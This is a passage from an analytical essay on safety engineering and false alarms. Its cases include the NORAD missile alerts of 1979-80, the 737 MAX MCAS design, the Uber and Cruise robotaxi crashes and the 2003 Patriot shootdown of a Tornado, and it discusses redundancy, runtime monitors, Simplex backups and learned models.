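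NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The direct lines from the sensors exposed the error. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles.

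Brown wrote that the officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes, while *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. By then ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft had taken off. The President was not aboard.

NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Air Force later built a separate test centre for $16 million.

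### The digit 2 in place of zero

The alarms of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent continuously so that the other posts would notice if a communication line went dead. These filler messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip in the minicomputer that prepared the messages began replacing some zeros with 2s, so "000" could become "002" or "200". Borning notes that the messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting such errors.

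NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and showed no missiles. Its officers had no screen showing what they were sending to everyone else.

The first false numbers appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate centre's showed 9,000 for a similarly short time. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began an investigation. On 3 June the errors lasted much longer. The following timeline combines a memo from Brown to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), with the chronology in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). Where these documents are unclear, it follows Podvig's reconstruction.

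| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
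| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The alert therefore lasted 33 minutes, not the 3 minutes and 12 seconds that Borning gives.

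During the missile display conference, the Pentagon's display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already hit their targets. The officers on the call were alive and could talk to one another, which made the report hard to believe. Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. It had also installed a program to catch false messages. On 6 June the error returned, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO also lists a threat assessment conference for that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, says the alarm did not reach that level. NORAD finally switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software.

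Some doubt remains about whether the chip caused the false warnings. Podvig points out that inserting 2s does not explain the 9,000 missiles displayed on 28 May or the 6 displayed on 6 June. The National Security Archive adds that NORAD later failed to make the suspected chip malfunction again.

### Procedures that continued after the doubt

Every post could check NORAD's messages against direct sensor data, which kept anyone from believing in the attack for long. According to Brown's memo, the boards that displayed the false missiles also showed that the sensors had detected none, so the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. But the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the response by convening a more serious conference nine minutes after NORAD had called the information false.

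Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher conference had its own procedures, and it prompted the Pacific Command to launch its command aircraft, which, according to the National Security Archive, stayed in the air for several hours.

Podvig thinks the senators' explanation is far too generous. He sees no good reason for the threat assessment conference, and thinks neither day's missile display conference should have been necessary if everyone understood the situation as the reports claim. In his view, the officers followed their checklists, which had no entry for a display they didn't trust and couldn't explain. The procedures were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which also shaped what the officers regarded as sound judgement. He concludes that having a human in the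 loop guarantees very little by itself.

SAC's first step, starting its bombers' engines, is easier to defend than the conference, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting their engines launches no weapons. The senators called it prudent for this reason. They still asked whether any checklist could cover every situation, and whether confused officers would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

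As part of the repairs, NORAD stopped using the attack format for line checks, added error-detecting codes and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's reports with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Officials mostly presented the alarms as evidence that the safeguards worked. After the 1979 alarm, Brown assured Carter that "the systems worked as designed". By June 1980, he privately told Carter that he had less confidence in the computers. But in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested telling the press that human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause.

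The record is too short to support such a strong claim. Officers correctly resolved all 147 possibly threatening detections from January 1979 to June 1980. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only error rates above about 2 percent. At the rate of detections in those months, a 2 percent error rate would mean about two mistakes a year. All 147 also occurred in peacetime, not during a crisis.

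GAO considered the false messages much more serious than Brown did. It wrote in 1981 that they "nearly caused an international crisis". GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and its summary of that testimony reports that false events were still occurring. But the auditors had examined computers and purchasing, and they cite no order or decision that brought the forces close to an attack. The timeline fits better with the conclusion of Hart and Goldwater, who concentrated on the alarms themselves and found that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

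The chain reaction that Borning feared is harder to dismiss. On 3 June, an American false alarm led some 100 bomber crews to start their engines. If Soviet forces had noticed and raised their own readiness, American officers could have taken this as independent confirmation of the attack on their screens, although the false alarm had caused it.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

People at the command posts had a second source and eventually believed it. On the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted without checking a second source.

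The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high, the engines add a force that pitches the nose up. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS so that the controls would feel much as they did on earlier 737s as the aircraft approached a stall.

A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack and supplied one of two flight control computers. Only one computer controlled MCAS on any flight, using the vane on its side. If that vane's reading was high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the movable horizontal tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would act again five seconds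 after they released it if the reading was still high.

An earlier design of MCAS had also required a second kind of evidence, a high load on the aircraft detected by an accelerometer. Boeing dropped this condition when it extended MCAS to low speeds, where an aircraft can approach a stall without such a load. At the same time, it raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

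Boeing's safety case depended on the pilots as the second safeguard. Boeing assumed they would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it within a few seconds, and switch off the electric motor if the movement continued. A US House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

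The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that when Boeing tested the pilots' reactions, it simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the faulty vane that could cause it. On the real aircraft, a false angle reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude on one side of the cockpit. The pilots were therefore not a safeguard independent of the sensor, because the same fault that triggered MCAS made it harder for them to work out what was wrong.

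On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its final report that a replacement angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

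A different crew had encountered the same fault on the previous flight. They switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. But they did not record the stall warning or their use of the switches in the log, so the mechanics lacked information that would have led them to the vane. The Indonesian investigators also listed Boeing's reliance on one sensor and its assumptions about pilots among the contributing factors.

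Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond, and the crew switched off the stabiliser motor. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

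Ethiopia's final report named MCAS and the false angle as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the report neglected the crew's handling of the speed. Ethiopia's investigators suspected that an electrical fault caused the false angle, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the vane.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

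Comparing two vanes can reveal a fault in either one, but not which one is wrong. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, which fails if two sensors share an error. As a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbed out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014, two of its three vanes froze at nearly the same angle. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. Stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

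### What confirmation costs

A system that waits for two channels to report a threat will miss some threats that one channel would have caught. Suppose each channel misses 5 percent of real threats and gives a false alarm in one trial in 1,000. The following table compares four rules for raising an alarm. The misses are independent, and the last column assumes that a tenth of false alarms have a common cause.

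| Rule | Misses | False alarms if independent | False alarms with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 2 in 1,000 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring both channels to agree almost doubles the misses compared with using one channel. Requiring any two of three channels to agree gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one channel alone, but the designer has to pay for three sensors, and the false alarm rate still can't fall below the rate of false alarms from the common cause.

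The redesigned MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight when its sensors disagree, so it will miss any real approach to a stall after that. This is acceptable because the pilots can fly the MAX without MCAS and still have a stall warning. It would not be acceptable for a missile warning system to switch itself off whenever its sensors disagree.

Confirmation also takes time, since the radars detect a missile minutes after the satellites do. Missiles launched from a submarine near the coast leave the least time for confirmation. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon misidentified a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom, woken by the Pentagon, wondered how to use the four or five minutes he might have left.

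An attacker might also destroy one of the two sources. Hart and Goldwater warn that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts early in an attack. If the rule still required radar confirmation, the attacker could block the response by destroying the radars. If officers accepted the satellites alone, they would lose protection against satellite errors during a severe crisis.

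### Whether more safeguards make a system safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have complex interactions between their parts and leave little time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts and connections that can fail in unexpected ways. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive, he regards the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents, and criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or one person's mistake instead of the design.

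The NORAD alarms fit the theory well, because in both cases a safeguard had created a new way to raise a false alarm. The 1979 alarm came from a test meant to make the computers more reliable, and the 1980 alarm came from messages meant to show that the lines were working.

Adding a safeguard can make a system more likely to fail. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 trials, independently of the others, but also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault that disables the whole system. With one channel, the system fails in about 101 of every 100,000 trials. A second channel reduces this to about 2.1. A third raises it to about 3, because it prevents only about 0.1 failures and adds about 1 through faults that disable the whole system.

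Sagan later extended the argument to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to calls for more guards. More guards may produce less security for three reasons. An added guard can create a fault that defeats the rest (a common-mode error), each guard may rely on the others to stay alert (social shirking), and people who feel better protected may take greater risks (overcompensation).

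In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a generic security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Because the simulation was built from those hypotheses, it can show that they are coherent, but not how often the problems they describe occur in real organisations.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations disagree with Perrow and Sagan about how much people can do to prevent accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They found redundancy useful. On a carrier, for example, several people follow each landing from different positions, and even a junior sailor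 can stop one by reporting a hazard on the deck. The researchers also credited constant training, letting people report small errors without punishment, and letting whoever knows most about a problem take charge, whatever their rank.

Sagan accepts part of this. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes his conclusion that the military controlled its nuclear weapons "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Sagan attributes the problems he found to inherent limits of organisations, not to incompetence.

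The carrier studies are good evidence that redundancy can work where people practise the real task every day and quickly see their mistakes. Missile warning officers, by contrast, rejected thousands of harmless signals but never had to recognise a real attack, so their experience could not show whether an extra check would make them miss one.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 also show that some kinds of redundancy are much better than others. One minicomputer prepared NORAD's messages for three of the four command posts, so the posts were not four independent sources. The direct lines from the satellites and Pave Paws bypassed that computer, so officers at SAC and the Pentagon could use them to check the false numbers.

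## Operating limits and situations the designers did not foresee

Extra sensors help only if a system can use what they detect. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in San Francisco with a pedestrian underneath it. One of its cameras was recording her legs, but the car then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her along the road. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the investigators identified no hardware or software failure.

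### Hazards without a fault

Safety engineers have traditionally focused on parts that fail. They estimate how often each component fails and add backups where a failure could hurt someone. The international standard ISO 26262 sets out this kind of work for the electronics in cars. It does not cover hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as an automatic emergency braking system that works as designed but stops the car for a shadow.

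ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that has not malfunctioned. The risk comes from a *functional insufficiency*, which means that either the specification leaves out a situation or a sensor or algorithm performs too poorly in it. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its terms fit Thule well. The insufficiency there was the assumption that every echo belonged to the latest pulse, and the triggering condition was the Moon's passage through the beams.

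The standard sorts situations by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. The examples in this table are for an automatic emergency brake.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: it stops for a parked lorry, and tests confirm this | Area 4: it would cope with a situation that nobody has tried |
| Hazardous | Area 2: it brakes for the shadow of a bridge, and engineers can reproduce the problem | Area 3: it would fail in a situation that nobody has tried |

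Developers shrink area 2, the known hazardous situations, by improving the function or restricting where it operates. They shrink area 3, the unknown ones, by searching for situations that nobody has listed, using long test drives, randomised simulations and reports from the road. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known hazard. The standard doesn't require developers to empty area 3, but it does require them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

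Mileage is weak evidence that an automated car can handle situations its designers did not foresee. According to the investigation report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, its cars had driven more than five million miles before October 2023 without injuring a pedestrian. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only injury rates above about one per 1.7 million miles. American drivers kill someone roughly once every 80 million miles, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show by mileage alone that its cars do no worse.

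Developers can also exclude a hazardous situation from the conditions of use. An automated system's *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds and weather. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the limits that Uber set for its self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona. They could drive at up to 45 mph on city and rural roads other than highways, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The automated system would engage only on routes that Uber had already mapped, but the human operator had to enforce the weather limit.

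In Jackson's formula, these limits belong to K, the domain assumptions. A company can keep this part of K true by choosing where and when to run the system, but that does not let it control what other people do on the road.

### When the controller's picture is wrong

Nancy Leveson developed a theory of accidents that can explain them even when no part has broken. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. To choose the right command, the controller needs a *process model*, which describes the current state of the process and how commands will change it. A world model supplies the terms for this description, and feedback supplies the details.

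Many accidents happen because a controller's process model differs from the actual process. The controller then gives a command that would be right if the state it has recorded were the real one. When an A320 landed at Warsaw, for example, its logic kept the spoilers locked because its process model still recorded the aircraft as airborne.

Leveson's hazard analysis, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps. Analysts decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the controllers and the paths of commands and feedback, look for unsafe commands, and work out what could cause them. In the third step, they consider four ways each command could lead to harm. The next table shows this step for one command that a driverless car can give itself, to pull over after a collision.

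| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The car stays in a fast lane after a light bump, and a lorry runs into it |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The car pulls over with a person trapped underneath |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The car moves off before anyone has checked the scene |
| The controller ends it too soon or continues too long | The car halts across a cycle lane, or keeps driving after a wheel starts to slip |

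For the trapped person, the fourth step is to identify why the computer might give the command anyway. It might have no way of recording that somebody is under the car, or it might have lost track of the person at the moment of impact. Either possibility leads to a safety rule that the car must not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby. Koopman draws the same lesson from the Cruise crash.

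System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) makes the search for hazards more manageable because it starts from the machine's finite list of commands rather than from everything that could happen on a road. But analysts still have to think of the situations in which each command would do harm, and their list can be as incomplete as McCarthy's list of conditions for using a rowboat. The table of unsafe commands is also much easier to fill in after a crash than before one.

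### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian between crossings

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph as she crossed ahead of it. The automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

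| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
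| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and had no speed for the woman, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software applied that label's goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along its lane. For more than two seconds, while she was walking towards the car's path, it therefore alternated between predicting that she would stand still and that she would move parallel to the car.

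Labelling her a pedestrian might not have been enough to correct this, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, and it never applied that label.

The car had enough time to stop. It was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. A rough calculation shows that it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on automatic braking.

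The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it within those limits. Uber had also programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left. The operator was supposed to handle such emergencies, and the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

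The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, but it switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed of impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the brake would have worked, but even a much less reliable one would have been worth having.

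Uber's path prediction did not account for people crossing roads between crosswalks, although its employees knew that they do. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves, and Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. A company may therefore list a situation as known because its trainers know about it, even though its programmers have not provided for it. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing cause of the crash.

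Uber made several changes before it resumed testing nine months later. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it included crossing between crosswalks among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing in an easier setting, a one-mile loop at a maximum of 25 mph.

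### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

The events in San Francisco were much harder to predict. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in the lane beside the Cruise car and threw her into its path. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after first contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again.

Cruise had programmed its cars to choose a response after each collision based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). Often the car would pull over out of traffic, and other times it would stay where it was. In this case, the software recorded a side impact and the car pulled over.

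Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the error to the software's inaccurate record of the pedestrian's position. She was so close to the car that its body hid much of her from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car could have stayed where it was, in the outermost lane, but its map also mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it moved on to look for an acceptable place to stop. Cruise called the map error a contributing factor, though not a leading cause.

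The car stopped again only because a wheel check found one wheel turning at a different rate from the others while the pedestrian was trapped underneath. The discrepancy put the software into a degraded mode that required a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, so it had no record that a person was there when it stopped.

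Cruise employees described tracking a pedestrian in such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and they had a point, since few engineers would have predicted this sequence of events. But the designers needed only to allow for the possibility that someone could be under the car after any collision with a person, which was easy to foresee. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

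Before the impact, the software also did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide with each other. It compared their predicted paths only with its own planned path. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane. Koopman takes this as proof that the car had enough time. It would have had to brake the instant she landed, but a car that reacted to the first collision would have had about two more seconds. Exponent thought that reacting to the first collision still might not have prevented the impact, which is hard to reconcile with its 0.78-second figure. Cruise redacted much of the analysis before releasing it, so the reason is unclear.

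California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, the company recalled the software in 950 cars and issued an update that it said would have kept the car stationary in the same situation. It had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the problem could recur. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

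### Kuwait, 2003: a silent aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The case involved a fault on the Tornado, but the account in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains no sign that any part of the Patriot had malfunctioned.

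The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. It based this on the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria when it began its descent towards its base. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

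Coalition aircraft carried IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which replies automatically to a coded radio signal. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted mode before take-off and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft's IFF replied to any signal during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes for it.

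The Patriot's error was much like that of the imaginary program that classifies a late airliner as hostile. Silence is good evidence of a missile only if friendly aircraft are rarely silent or few in number. In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war, among some 60 Patriot units. With millions of possible encounters, even a very improbable error was likely to happen eventually. Less than two weeks after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

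The most important fact the battery lacked was that a coalition aircraft was flying home through that airspace. The Tornado's crew were following the published speed and height procedures, so the air planners could have predicted its approach. But the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

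The airmen's process model was wrong as well. They had a procedure for returning without working IFF, but they could have used it only if they had known their IFF had failed. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The British recommendations included an IFF check after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and closer coordination between flight planners and airspace controllers. The Ministry of Defence said these changes were under way. The missile criteria belonged to the US Army, so the board could only send the Army the findings and ask liaison officers to follow up.

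### Checking assumptions during operation

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks, while a system is running, whether some of the system's domain assumptions still hold. For example, Uber's computer continuously compared its sensor data with its map to check that the car was on the planned route. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, it can warn someone, restrict what the system may do or start a fallback. An ice detector connected to the X-31A's flight computer could have served as a monitor for the assumption about the aircraft's unheated tube.

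Engineers can monitor an assumption only if they have written it down and a sensor can test it. Nobody at Uber had written "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" as an assumption to check. If somebody had, they would probably have seen that it was false and changed the software.

General checks can sometimes reveal a problem that the designers did not foresee. Cruise's comparison of wheel speeds did so by luck. In Tempe, the system's label for the pedestrian changed at least seven times in just over four seconds. A monitor could have slowed the car in response to those changes, without any rule about jaywalking. Out-of-distribution detectors apply a similar idea to learned models.

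But monitors also give false alarms, and these add up. If a car monitors 1,000 assumptions and each check gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, the car will have a false alarm about every ten hours.

### A simpler backup

Some engineers pair a complicated controller with a simple one that they can verify thoroughly. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) calls this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. The complicated controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the well-tried control laws of the 747.

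For a car, the decision module might switch according to stopping distance. If the car travels at speed v, and the backup brakes with deceleration a after a delay t, it needs a distance of

v² / 2a + vt

At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is about 33 metres, so the module must switch before a stationary obstacle is closer than that. If the formula's assumptions hold, the car will stop in time however badly the complicated controller behaves.

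The design still depends on a world model, but it makes fewer assumptions. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need more than 200 metres to stop. The module must also receive the correct distance to the obstacle. If it had relied on Uber's predictions in Tempe, nothing would have triggered the switch until about 1.5 seconds before impact, because until then the software did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path. A backup with its own sensors, such as Volvo's emergency brake, would not have depended on those predictions.

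### When the fallback does harm

Simplex works only if the simple controller has a safe action available. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air. Engineers call the state a driverless car reaches at the end of its fallback a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman warns that the name overstates how safe this state is, because the term means only a stable, stopped condition that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash.

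It can be dangerous for a car to stop where it is on a motorway or in front of a fire engine, so Cruise had a reason to make its cars pull over. San Francisco officials had complained for months about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. If so, Cruise reduced the hazard of stranded cars but introduced another that it had not recognised.

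A remote operator can help choose between stopping and moving. Cruise's operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. This argument is persuasive for a car that has just hit someone, because blocking a lane for a few seconds does little harm.

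Remote help can fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said that its cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes sent requests for confirmation to a remote operator. So many requests came in during the power cut that replies were slow, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them handled the outage. Its remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts, which they had lacked.

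### Learning from incident reports

Incident reports can alert developers to a situation after it has done harm, and sometimes before it does serious harm. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. It received two such reports about Cruise cars and pedestrians, found two public accounts of other Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, and used all four in an investigation of how the cars behaved around pedestrians.

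A reporting system depends on what companies put in their reports. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports on the October crash, although it had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their first meeting. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The extra time may make first reports more complete, but regulators will also learn of some hazards later.

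Developers also have to make a correction that works. In late 2025, the Austin school district in Texas reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. NHTSA was already investigating after a similar incident in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December. Every American driver learns about stopped school buses, so the situation was foreseeable. The district recorded further violations after Waymo had updated the software, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

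## What learned models and language models change

Driverless cars such as Waymo's learn much of their world model from examples, so when one passes a stopped school bus, engineers may find no written rule to correct. With learned models, engineers don't have to list every relevant fact in advance, but it is harder for them to find out which facts the car's software uses.

### Learning from examples

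To train a model, engineers collect examples, such as camera images with the labels "pedestrian" and "bicycle". A program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model labels most of the examples correctly. Engineers still have to choose the sensors, but nobody has to write down what distinguishes a bicycle from a pedestrian, and the model can learn patterns that no engineer noticed. A model trained on several years of radar data from Thule could have learned to treat moonrises as harmless, but nobody had such data when the alarm came in 1960.

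The false alarm at Thule depended on the assumption that every echo belonged to the latest pulse, which an engineer could find in the system's design. In a neural network, the most common kind of learned model, such an assumption has no single location and may depend on millions of parameters. Some researchers try to translate these parameters into concepts that people understand. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. In Jackson's terms, engineers can't write down all the domain assumptions of a learned model because they don't know which features of the world it relies on.

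Repairs are also less predictable. Engineers can add examples of moonrises and retrain the model, but this may change how it responds to other inputs, so they have to repeat their earlier tests.

### Confident about an object from no known class

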